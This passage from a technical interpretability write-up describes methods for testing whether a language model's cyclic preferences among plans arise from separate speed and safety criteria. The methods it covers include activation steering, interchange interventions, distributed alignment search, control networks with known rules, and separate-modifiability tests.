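Scaling is more informative. If the choice depends only on the difference in overall appeal between two plans, multiplying that difference by a positive number makes a preference stronger or weaker but never reverses it. Scaling a general preference direction this way therefore shouldn't take the model from ranking the plans X, Y, Z, through a cycle, to ranking them Z, Y, X.

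A small addition also distinguishes safety from general appeal. Adding half a point of safety to Y leaves it only 2.5 points safer than X, so under the threshold rule the model should keep choosing X at the same rate. Half a point of extra appeal, however, should help Y at least slightly.

### Swapping one value for another

An interchange intervention tests a more exact hypothesis. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start by writing the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a small program whose intermediate values a researcher can set by hand. For the running example, the program reads both plans' scores, computes the safety gap, checks whether it is at least 3, and returns a choice. The test then has five steps:

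1. Pick a base prompt, whose answer the swap may change, and a source prompt, which supplies the new value.
2. Run the network on the source prompt and record the part of its activations that should hold the first plan's safety.
3. Run the network on the base prompt, overwrite the same part with the recorded values, and let the rest of the calculation continue.
4. Make the same replacement in the causal model and see which plan it chooses.
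5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and count how often the network and the causal model agree.

The rate of agreement is called interchange intervention accuracy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how models keep track of a person's pronouns.

Suppose the base prompt offers X (speed 9, safety 2) first and Z (speed 5, safety 6) second. The safety gap is 4, so the intact model picks Z. The source prompt offers W (speed 1, safety 4) first. After the swap, the causal model compares X with Z using W's safety value of 4 for X. The safety gap is now 2, so the causal model chooses by speed and picks X.

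W's low speed is deliberate. Z would win if the swap had no effect, or if it also carried over W's speed, because X would then have speed 1 and safety 4. The network should choose X only if the swap changes safety and leaves speed alone. Y would be a less informative source, because transferring all of Y, including its speed of 7, would also make X win.

Many other swaps shouldn't change the choice, and a network that the intervention doesn't affect will match the causal model on all of them. The researcher should therefore report the two kinds of swap separately, or at least use equal numbers of each.

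Swaps can also distinguish causal models that predict the same cycle. Suppose the base prompt offers a first plan with speed 9 and safety 4 and a second with speed 3 and safety 6, and the source prompt compares X with Z, where safety decides the choice. If the network stores a verdict from its safety criterion, the swap copies in "the second plan is safer by enough", and the network should pick the second plan. If the network instead has a single evaluator that counts each point of safety as 2 when the gap is wide, the swap copies in that weight. The first plan then gains 6 for speed and loses 4 for safety, so the network should still pick it.

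### Learning where the network stores the value

Step 2 assumes that the researcher knows which activations to copy. Geiger and colleagues show how easily a reasonable guess can be wrong, using a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads each input over two hidden units. It then adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

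For the inputs 0 and 1, the result is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Copying the first hidden unit from a run with the inputs 1 and 1 would make the answer "true" if that unit alone stored the first input, but the result only rises to −0.26. The network stores the first input across more than one unit. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and then rotates back, the result is 0.08 and the answer is "true".

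Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rotation so that swaps produce the answers the causal model predicts. In the original version, the researcher chooses how many dimensions to swap. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns that number too.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used Boundless DAS on a task close to a threshold rule. They prompted Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to output "yes" only if a price fell between two limits. They compared four causal models that would each solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish between them.

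| What the causal model computes | Best interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| separate checks against both limits | 86% |
| the midpoint of the two limits | 70% |
| the two limits as a single interval | 72% |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. Random rotations scored about 50% for the causal models with separate checks and 60% for the other two. The evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit is therefore good. A similar experiment for a safety threshold could compare a causal model that checks the gap against 3 with one that computes a weighted total.

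The rotation matrix in this experiment has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the method can find patterns that the network doesn't normally use. When Wu and colleagues applied it to a network with random weights, some alignments reached 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer. But these alignments fell to 0% on new inputs and instructions. The alignment in Alpaca generalized better. After training on the limits $5.49 and $8.49, it scored 94%, and it scored 95% on the limits $2.51 and $5.51. It also worked with irrelevant text before the instruction and with the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "true" and "false".

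Restricting the search to rotations also matters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

A learned alignment may also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in addition problems, training an alignment on 1,024 pairs of problems. On 64 held-out pairs, the swaps produced the right answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. This doesn't prove that the network doesn't represent the carried digit, because the search covers only one family of representations and may miss one that is in it.

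A test of a preference cycle among X, Y and Z has to keep all three out of the training data, as with probes. The held-out prompts should include new scores, new wordings and the reverse order.

Even a swap that passes held-out tests can work for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can activate a dormant pathway that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Suppose one activation records a plan's safety but no later layer reads it, while a second activation is always 0 but would make the model favour the plan if it rose. A search might choose the direction halfway between the two. Importing a safety of 4 into a plan with a safety of 2 then changes the pair of activations from (2, 0) to (3, 1). The rise in the second activation changes the choice, although the network's normal choices depend on neither activation. A useful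 check is to swap each activation separately, which would have no effect in this example.

A swap may also move something other than the intended verdict. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implied another. They found two separate records of which words were present where the model had appeared to store a verdict on whether one word implied the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". An apparent safety verdict could likewise be just the two plans' safety scores, stored side by side.

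### How much steering is too much

Steering and swapping can both create combinations of activations that the network never produces on its own, a problem examined in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Either intervention can therefore break a cycle through general damage to the network, as a removal can.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two effects of steering separately in models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using pairs of opposite answers to the same question. Preference was the log-odds of one answer against the other, and utility was the log-odds that the model would give either of the two. As steering strength increased, preference changed in a nearly straight line at first, then the curve bent and flattened. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength grew in either direction.

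The proposed explanation for the decline is that activations leave the region where training had concentrated them. Curves based on this idea fit the data closely, but a curve for preference has up to nine adjustable constants, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The measurements are useful whether or not the explanation is right. Suppose strong steering leaves a model with a 6% chance of answering "X" and a 2% chance of answering "Z". X is three times as likely as Z, but the model would say something else 92% of the time. An experimenter who looks only at the ratio would count this as a clear preference for X.

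Written answers can deteriorate abruptly as steering gets stronger. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers passed a coherence check at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar decline under uniform steering. Its steered and ordinary answers also differed greatly in length, so it compares only the first 50 tokens. The same precaution makes sense for models that reason before they choose.

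In the running example, the researcher can use the safety scores to set the dose. On equally fast plans, the researcher measures how far the reading moves when safety rises by one point, then steers by that distance times the number of points to add. The scores run from 1 to 9, so X can gain at most 7 points before its reading leaves the familiar range. Z can gain only 3, so adding the same amount to every plan is also limited to 3 points. For scaling, it helps to multiply each score's distance from the average instead of the score itself. Doubling the scores 2, 4 and 6 would give 4, 8 and 12, while doubling their distances from the average of 4 gives 0, 4 and 8, with the same gaps.

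Doses should be measured with steering vectors scaled to length 1. According to *Genesis Steering* (2026), longer vectors otherwise look more efficient just because of their length. In one of the paper's models, the raw vectors ranged in length from about 2.8 to 5.9, so adding each vector once would have produced steps of very different sizes.

Random directions need to have the same length as the safety vector and be applied at the same positions in the text. If the safety vector were no different from 24 random ones, it would have the largest effect 1 time in 25. Shu also compared a learned direction with its reverse, which is a good control because it has the same length. The speed direction is a good control too, because the cycle should respond to it differently.

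The score should measure whether the predicted change occurred. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separately counts how often an intervention changes an agent's action and how often it produces the intended action. With only two plans to choose from, these counts are the same whenever the intended plan is the one the model didn't choose, so the researcher has to score the whole triple to distinguish them. Adding 2 to X should flip the choice between X and Z, leave the other two choices unchanged, and leave the model just as likely to give a valid answer. The researcher should set the limit for valid answers in advance and discard any dose that fails it, even if the cycle broke as predicted.

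### A hidden state attached to a meaningless option

In all the interventions so far, the network is being steered, or has a swapped value, when it makes the choice. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) switched the steering off before the choice. They built a direction for valence (how good or bad a state is) from the difference between passages about positive states, such as relief, and passages about negative ones, such as dread.

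In each session, a model "visited" two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model along the valence direction during visits to only one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

Positive steering on a zone made the model describe it more pleasantly and choose it more often, but the model may have chosen it only because of what it had written. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser used the cache, the stored results of earlier calculations that a model uses as it continues a text. They had the model write all the descriptions without steering, then processed the same text again and steered only while the model built its cache for one zone. Although the visible text was identical in every condition, the model still favoured the zone with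 positive steering and avoided the one with negative steering, and both effects grew with stronger steering.

They measured the effect in nats, the unit of natural log-odds. In one session that they print in full, steering raised the model's preference for the steered zone from 1.78 to 3.53 nats, or odds of about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The same shift would turn a 50% chance of choosing a zone into about 85%. This is a single example, not an average, and the model would have chosen the same zone without steering.

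The effect was robust in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. When Berg and Kaiser combined the question about continuing with one about which zone to avoid, valence had a larger effect in all seven models than the strongest of 24 random directions. Most models could still repeat the descriptions accurately after steering, so damaged memory probably doesn't explain the effect. In the five models with a robust effect, directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects than valence.

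The added vector was large, between 15% and 70% as long as typical activations at full strength, depending on the model. Berg and Kaiser chose the highest strength at which at least 75% of the passages remained coherent and the text had measurably shifted in the intended direction. In the three models where they tried weaker steering, they could still detect an effect at one thirty-second of full strength.

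They also compared four stages in the training of OLMo-2-32B. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. It was fairly small after training on example answers, and it approached its final size during direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Yet the valence directions at the first and last stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means the same direction.

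This illustrates well the difference between representing a property and counting it in an option's favour. It isn't conclusive, because the descriptions' visible tone also had little effect on the base model's choices, so a base model may just be bad at answering such questions. Berg and Kaiser don't claim that any of the models experience the states.

### Attaching safety without words

The same method could assign hidden speed and safety scores to three meaningless labels. While the model reads "Plan K7", the researcher would steer its internal scores to those of X, then do the same with two other labels for Y and Z. With the steering off, the model would then choose between the labels in pairs. If it cycled as predicted, the cycle couldn't come from written numbers, the length of the descriptions or the order of the attributes, because the text would contain none of these. Assigning the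 labels at random would control for preferences for particular names.

Some of Berg and Kaiser's results suggest this could work. The effect appeared even when the conversation contained only a zone's name and an empty reply, though in Gemma random directions also had strong effects. The state also seemed to become a property of the zone rather than a record of the model's own visit. When the text described visits by someone named Maya, steering those visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models.

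The design could also measure the shape of the safety criterion, which determines whether the criterion can produce a cycle. The researcher would attach only safety, first with a gap of 2 between two labels and then with a gap of 4. If the criterion counts every point equally, the log-odds should double. If it follows the cubed function from the first section, they should increase eightfold. If it follows the threshold rule, the model should show no preference at the smaller gap and a clear one at the larger.

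Valence is a poor substitute for safety in this experiment because it is so close to a general preference that steering with it could make any label win. A more specific direction might affect choices too little. The fast and slow directions usually changed how models described the pace of their surroundings but moved their choices less than valence did, perhaps because a fast zone isn't obviously better than a slow one. The question would have to make speed and safety matter, for example by asking for a plan to deliver medicine.

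Some of the concept directions also made models favour or avoid a zone in the same way whether the steering was positive or negative, which suggests an aversion to steering itself. This aversion could hide a cycle by making the most strongly steered labels less appealing. It couldn't create a cycle by itself, because it lowers each label's appeal by a fixed amount. The researcher could reduce the problem by adding a neutral direction so that all three labels receive the same total amount of steering.

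## Trying the method on networks whose criteria are known

The tests described so far are based on predictions about what a network with several criteria should do, but no one knows how often they give the right answer. They might indicate several criteria in a network that has one, or miss a second criterion. To find out, researchers can run the whole procedure on networks whose criteria they already know. It should find several criteria in networks that have them (positive controls) but not in networks with a single evaluator (negative controls).

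*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Random networks are a fairly easy negative control for the study of cycles, because they have learned no trade-off between speed and safety. A harder control is a trained network that cycles reliably but has only one evaluator.

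### Four networks to train

All four networks choose between plans with scores from 1 to 9 for speed, safety and economy.

- The single-score network adds up twice the speed, the safety and the economy of each plan, and picks the higher total.
- The two-step network picks the safer plan if the plans differ in safety by 3 or more, and otherwise the faster one.
- The three-ordering network ranks the plans by speed, safety or economy, each a third of the time.
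- The pair-weighted network adds speed to safety, but the weight it gives safety depends on how far apart the two plans are.

The pair-weighted network is most useful if it makes exactly the same choices as the two-step network. The weights in the first section, 0.5 for small safety gaps and 2 for large ones, reproduce the cycle but not every other choice. For example, if one plan has speed 9 and safety 2 and another has speed 2 and safety 5, the faster plan wins by 7 to 6 with these weights, but the two-step rule picks the safer one. Weights of 0 for small gaps and 3 for large ones remove the difference, because a safety lead of 3 or more then counts for at least 9, and a speed lead cannot exceed 8.

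The experimenter needs two triples, because no triple makes both the two-step and the three-ordering network cycle. The two-step rule cycles only when safety ranks the plans in the reverse order of speed. In the three-ordering network, those two rankings then cancel out, so every majority follows the economy ranking and there is no cycle. The experimenter can test the two-step network on the running example, with an economy score of 5 for every plan, and the three-ordering network on the rotated triple described earlier, in which each plan beats one rival on two of the three attributes.

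Training the three-ordering network on randomly drawn answers would only teach it to give each answer a fixed probability. To make it switch between orderings, the experimenter can put a random digit from 1 to 3 in every prompt and use it to select the ordering, without telling the person who runs the tests what the digit means.

### What each network should show

Training a small network only on scores doesn't teach it to respond to bold type, so the training prompts should include a marker for how much safety stands out. The marker multiplies safety scores in three of the networks. In the three-ordering network, it raises the share of choices that follow the safety ranking.

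| Network | Intact | Growing emphasis on safety | Safety removed | Speed removed | 2 points of safety added to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z, then Z, Y, X | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X | X, Y, Z |
| Two-step | cycle | cycle, then Z, Y, X | X, Y, Z | two ties, Z over X | X, Y, Z |
| Pair-weighted | cycle | cycle, then Z, Y, X | X, Y, Z | two ties, Z over X | X, Y, Z |
| Three-ordering (rotated triple) | cycle, 67% on each pair | cycle, then Y, Z, X | X over Y, two ties | Z over X, two ties | X, Y, Z |

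The single-score network never cycles, so a researcher would not normally look inside it. But removing speed from it gives the ranking Z, Y, X, the same ranking a separate safety evaluator would produce. Including this network shows how often the ablation test gives a false positive when used alone.

The two-step and pair-weighted networks have identical rows, and only an interchange intervention can tell them apart. The swap from the previous section that copies in either a safety verdict or a weight works here if the second plan in the base prompt has a speed of 2 instead of 3. At a speed of 3, the two plans would tie when the weight is 3.

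The two-step network has two criteria, but its safety criterion doesn't rank plans separated by small gaps, so it isn't an evaluator. A positive control for several evaluators needs a variant whose safety criterion ranks all the plans. A later step would follow that ranking when the safety gap is at least 3 or when the speed criterion gives no preference. With speed removed, the variant should rank the plans Z, Y, X instead of leaving two ties.

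### Counting the errors

The experimenter trains many copies of each network from different random starting weights. A tester who doesn't know which copy is which then runs the whole procedure, from finding the directions to the final verdict, with every cut-off fixed in advance. The false-positive rate is the share of single-score and pair-weighted copies in which the tester reports several criteria. The miss rate is the share of two-step and three-ordering copies in which the tester does not. Attributing the three-ordering network's cycle to competition within a single decision is a different error and should be counted separately.

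Researchers should also calculate the error rate separately for each network. If the procedure wrongly reports several criteria in 20 of 50 pair-weighted copies and none of 50 single-score copies, the combined error rate is 20%, but a researcher studying a model whose preferences cycle should expect a rate closer to 40%.

The number of copies limits how low an error rate the experiment can establish. If the test gives no false positives in 20 copies, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% takes about 60 copies, again with no false positives.

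Even fairly low error rates can leave a positive result in doubt. Suppose one in ten language models with a stable cycle has several criteria, and the procedure has a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%. Among 100 such models, it would correctly report several criteria in 8 and wrongly report them in 9, so more than half of its positive reports would be false.

### Models trained to have known preferences

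Fine-tuning a language model is the easiest way to give it a known preference. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes and always picked the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per agent but not the weights.

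Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models were asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, their answers correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. For models without the training, these correlations were near zero (0.10 and −0.01). Training the models further on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

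This is close to the single-score network, with 100 different scores in one model. But the learned weights only approximate the intended ones, so a researcher using such a model as a control would have to measure what it learned. Logistic regression, the method used to estimate the weights, also assumes a weighted sum, so it would have assigned a weight to safety even if a model had learned a threshold. And because the parameters of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are not public, outside researchers can't test ablation or steering on them.

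Asking the model which criteria it uses can't replace the internal tests, because its answer could be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that fine-tuning could have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model then recalls.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides another single-score control, this time in a model whose weights are available. The paper fine-tuned the model to follow a chosen utility function with a preset risk tolerance, and the model's choices matched that function closely.

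*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) comes closest to measuring a miss rate. The researchers trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. After training, the models picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. Each is the simplest possible single-score network, with one option above all the others and no trade-off.

Jiang and colleagues had separately found a "value axis" in the original model, using conversations in which a player guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. The axis is the mean difference between activations after and before the words that satisfied the rule. When they placed each option in the model's answer, the trained word had the highest reading on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. Picking the word with the highest reading would therefore miss the preferred word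 64% of the time.

The axis looks much better under a looser criterion. The share of trials in which the trained word came out highest rose in 44 of the 50 models, so counting any rise as a detection gives a miss rate of 12%. But the share would also have risen in about half of the models if the axis had drifted at random, so a miss rate means little without the same criterion's false-positive rate.

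A plausible explanation for the misses is that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its current course more than the appeal of an option, as Jiang and colleagues conclude. In ten of the models, they also read the axis on the words in the user's prompt, before the model had answered. The trained word scored highest there in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after. In the original model, steering an option along the axis at that position didn't make the model choose it more often, but steering along a related "boundary" axis raised the choice rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. A researcher who tested only the value axis in the prompt could have concluded that the preference wasn't represented there.

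### The same choices from different mechanisms

A network fine-tuned to make the choices a rule prescribes may not compute them the way the rule does. The two-step rule depends only on the gap in speed and the gap in safety, each of which runs from −8 to 8. A network could therefore store the rule as a single table of 17 × 17 = 289 answers, with no separate criterion for safety. The experimenter would still label this network a positive control, so if the method correctly found no separate criteria, the experimenter would count that result as a miss. Testing the network on new pairs of plans wouldn't expose the table, because the same gaps occur in many pairs.

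Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show that similar training can produce different mechanisms. They repeated the experiment with fictional characters on open-weight Qwen3 models, using adapters (small sets of added weights). One 32-billion-parameter model learned to follow the intended weights in its choices before it could describe those choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

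They then froze the model at each of these two stages and trained a small adapter on it for a new character. They collected 32 pairs of adapters. Each pair had the same character, data, settings and starting weights, and differed only in the frozen model. In every case, the model's choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of at least 0.9. On average, the adapters on the later model influenced decisions most at layer 38, while those on the earlier model did so at layer 49. Both groups had learned the same kind of weighted sum, so this is evidence that a mechanism's location can vary, but not that the number of criteria can.

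The experiment also illustrates why a difference between groups of control networks isn't enough to classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each model used the same parts of its adapter for choosing and for reporting. The score averaged 0.34 (standard deviation 0.26) in models with accurate reports and 0.08 (standard deviation 0.10) in the others. They state that it distinguishes groups, not individual models. If the scores were normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.2 would misclassify about 29% of the models with accurate reports and 12% of the others.

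### Building the criteria in

One remedy is to write the network's weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The two-step rule could be written as a short program, and the programmer would know where the network computes each step. But unlike trained networks, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations and don't store several features in overlapping directions, so methods that work on them may fail on a language model.

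The choice of architecture can also rule out some mechanisms. A network that must reduce each plan to one number before comparing plans can't learn the two-step rule. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind on cyclic preferences, it did no better than guessing, while their general preference model learned them almost perfectly. The general preference model would be a useful extra negative control, because it produces cycles with a single evaluator whose weights depend on the prompt but not on the pair of options.

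For positive controls, the experimenter can train a separate module for each criterion. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues did this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), using agents that moved around a grid to keep four internal resources at set levels. The modular agent had four networks, each rewarded for only one resource. It added up the networks' values for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. The comparison agent had one network with as many parameters as the four combined (1.09 million), rewarded for all four resources together.

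Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one resource at a level the agents had never encountered. In 50 runs of each agent, the single-network agent lost control of the other three resources and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable. This resembles a test of whether one criterion can change without disturbing the others, but it isn't an ablation, because every module still had the fixed resource in its input and both agents kept learning.

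The modular agent has separate evaluators, like the variant of the two-step network, but it adds their values together and so chooses like the single-score network. This means it can't cycle among moves in a given situation. Testing the procedure on it would show whether the procedure can find several evaluators when there is no cycle. The agent with one network is a well-matched negative control. Replacing the addition with a threshold on one module's lead would turn the modular agent into a two-step network.

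A third remedy is to constrain the internal values during training. In interchange intervention training, the experimenter writes the intended rule as a program and assigns each of its intermediate values to a part of the network. Training then includes swaps like those in the previous section and penalizes the network when its answer after a swap differs from the program's answer after the same swap. A two-step network trained this way would have to keep its safety verdict in one part and its speed comparison in another.

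Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that with this method the assigned parts behaved as intended, but other parts of the network still affected the answer. A table of 289 answers could remain in those other parts. Their stricter version therefore also swaps the unassigned parts and penalizes any change in the answer. On the 16 tasks they evaluated, they trained until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. In a separate check using mean ablation, only the assigned parts affected the answer. Under zero ablation, other parts did too, which could mean that the networks don't follow the intended program exactly or that zero ablation is unreliable.

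The resulting benchmark has 86 small transformers with known circuits, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. None chooses between options with several attributes, so none approximates any of the four networks, but the same procedure could produce all four. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the transformers to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, outperformed subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons had found the two methods about equally good, but they covered only a few tasks and mostly used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand.

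Even this comparison may have been somewhat unfair to gradient-based methods, because the strict training left the networks with very small gradients. Swap tests, on the other hand, should do unusually well on these networks, because the training rewards a network for responding to swaps as the program predicts. Error rates for swap tests should therefore be measured on modular networks, while networks trained with swaps are better suited to testing ablation and steering.

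These transformers usually took one to eight hours each to train on a single graphics processor. If the four control networks took as long, training 60 copies of each would take 240 to 1,920 processor hours in total. Gupta and colleagues regard their small networks as a minimum test, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large model. Success on the small networks is much weaker evidence about how a method will do on a large one.

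A more realistic version would train one open-weight language model on four fictional characters, each following one of the four rules. Adapters make this practical, and freezing some layers gives partial control over where the model stores the rules. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports of its preferences were much more accurate than when they also trained later layers. But freezing layers doesn't determine how many criteria the model learns. To control that, the experimenter would have to add the strict swaps to the adapters' training. Gupta and colleagues have tested those swaps only on much smaller networks.

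## Which results would support several evaluators

A preference cycle is evidence for several evaluators only to the extent that the other possible causes predict different results. The table compares these predictions. "Random variation" means that the model makes errors around one weighted sum of speed and safety, and that these errors are equally common on every pair. The mixture column uses the triple with three attributes and rotated scores, because a model that reliably follows two rankings cannot produce a cycle. The other columns use the running example.

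| Test | Random variation | Position preference | One evaluator, weights vary by pair | Several criteria | Mixture of orderings | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the options' order | no stable cycle | cycle reverses | cycle keeps its direction | cycle keeps its direction | cycle keeps its direction | weights, criteria, mixture |
| Triangle sum | at most 2 | up to 3 | up to 3 | up to 3 | at most 2 | variation, mixture; position, weights, criteria |
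| Emphasize safety | X, Y, Z, then Z, Y, X | no change | X, Y, Z, then cycle, then Z, Y, X | X, Y, Z, then cycle, then Z, Y, X | cycle, then Y, Z, X | weights, criteria |
| Remove safety | X, Y, Z | cycle remains | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X over Y, two ties | variation, weights, criteria |
| Remove speed | Z, Y, X | cycle remains | Z over X and two ties, or Z, Y, X | Z over X and two ties, or Z, Y, X | Z over X, two ties | weights, criteria, and sometimes variation or mixture |
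| Remove a random direction | little change, or rates near 50% | little change, or rates near 50% | little change, or rates near 50% | little change, or rates near 50% | little change, or rates near 50% | all five |
| Copy in a safety comparison from another prompt | no such comparison to copy | no effect | a weight moves | a verdict moves | a choice of ranking moves | none |

The columns for several criteria and for one evaluator with varying weights differ only in the last row, so only the swap can distinguish these two causes. When a researcher removes speed, either cause can leave ties or a full ranking, depending on whether small safety gaps affect the model's preferences.

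### Three claims of rising strength

Behaviour is enough to establish the weakest claim, that the model uses several attributes. If the model reliably picks the safer of two equally fast plans and the faster of two equally safe ones, it uses both attributes. A single weighted sum of speed and safety would produce the same choices.

Supporting the claim that the model has several criteria requires intervening inside the network. One change has to alter the effect of safety on choices without altering the effect of speed, and another has to do the reverse. The model must still correctly identify which plan is safer and which is faster, or the changes may only have destroyed information. A single evaluator could pass this test if it stores its weights for speed and safety in separate places. In the control experiments from the previous section, researchers should therefore score this claim separately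 from the next one.

The strongest claim is that the model has several evaluators, each of which ranks the options on its own. For this to be true, the safety part must rank X, Y and Z even though neighbouring plans differ by only 2 points in safety. Finding the ranking Z, Y, X after removing speed isn't enough to support the claim, because a weighted sum, or a model that falls back on small safety gaps, would also produce that ranking.

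A swap can test whether the ranking already exists in the intact network. The source prompt compares X with Y, where Y is slightly safer but speed decides. The base prompt offers two equally fast plans with safety scores of 7 and 4, so the model normally picks the first. The researcher copies the safety comparison from the source into the base. If a safety evaluator produced the comparison, it ranks the second plan as safer, and the model should switch to that plan. If the safety criterion ignores gaps below 3, there is no ranking to copy, and the model should split its choices. If the network has one evaluator that gives safety a weight of 0.5 when the gap is small, the model should still pick the first plan with the copied weight. A matching test for speed would use X against Z as its source, where safety outweighs speed.

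Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted total produces each answer. This image suggests several evaluators, but their evidence for it consists of choices. They acknowledge that they have no independent confirmation of the orderings they inferred, and that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors correlated across comparisons. They suggest studying the models' activations as a next step.

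### Separate modifiability

Psychologists have long had to divide processes into parts they can't observe directly. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, calls two parts of a process modules if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence is a pair of manipulations that each change only one part and, ideally, a separate measure of each part.

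In the running example, the manipulations are the gains on the safety and speed directions. The safety measure is how often the model picks the safer of two equally fast plans, and the speed measure is how often it picks the faster of two equally safe ones. Four things then have to be true:

- changing the safety gain changes the safety measure
- changing the safety gain leaves the speed measure alone
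- changing the speed gain changes the speed measure
- changing the speed gain leaves the safety measure alone

Sternberg explains why a researcher needs all four. If the speed measure stays the same when the safety gain changes, the measure may just be insensitive. Under the threshold rule, even halving the speed gain wouldn't change the speed measure, because any lead in speed still decides between equally safe plans. A stronger manipulation is to reflect the speed readings around their average of 5, so that 9 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 7. The model should then pick the slower plan.

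Sternberg also wants manipulations that change how a part operates without adding, deleting or replacing any part. By this standard, scaling a criterion is better than removing it, because a network that has lost a criterion may solve the problem in another way.

Two of the four conditions require showing that something did not change, which takes precise data. Sternberg suggests equivalence tests, which assume an effect exists until the data rule out all but a small one. Suppose the model picks the faster plan in 90% of trials both with and without the change to safety, and the researcher will tolerate a difference of up to 5 percentage points. With 50 answers per condition, the true difference could still be as large as about 10 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 200 answers per condition.

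The method can also miss criteria that interact. Under the threshold rule, speed affects the choice between X and Z only if the safety gain is below 0.75. A researcher testing that pair would find that the effect of speed changes with safety, and might wrongly conclude that the model has one criterion. Pairs that differ on only one attribute avoid this problem.

Even a clean result is weak evidence for several evaluators. Kersten (2016) points out in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models* that the modules such methods reveal are functions that unfold over time and need not be components with a location. Two operations could be separately modifiable even if neither ranks the options by itself.

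### Double dissociation

Researchers who study brain damage use a related argument. If damage to one region impairs only the first of two tasks, and damage to another region impairs only the second, they have found a double dissociation. Sternberg notes that the four conditions are formally the same as his. However, the measures in a double dissociation come from separate tasks, each of which may involve many operations.

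The model's two tasks could be choosing a plan and answering which plan is safer, as in the removal experiments. If removing safety affected only the choice, the question might just be easier than the choice. Another removal that disrupted the answer but not the choice would rule out that explanation. Together, the results would show that knowing about safety and favouring it depend on partly different operations. To look for separate speed and safety criteria, the researcher would instead use choices between equally fast plans and choices between equally safe plans.

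Sternberg cites an analysis by Dunn and Kirsner showing that the usual interpretation assumes each manipulation affects only one process and each task depends on only one. Researchers can rarely be confident of either assumption, because that is what they are trying to find out.

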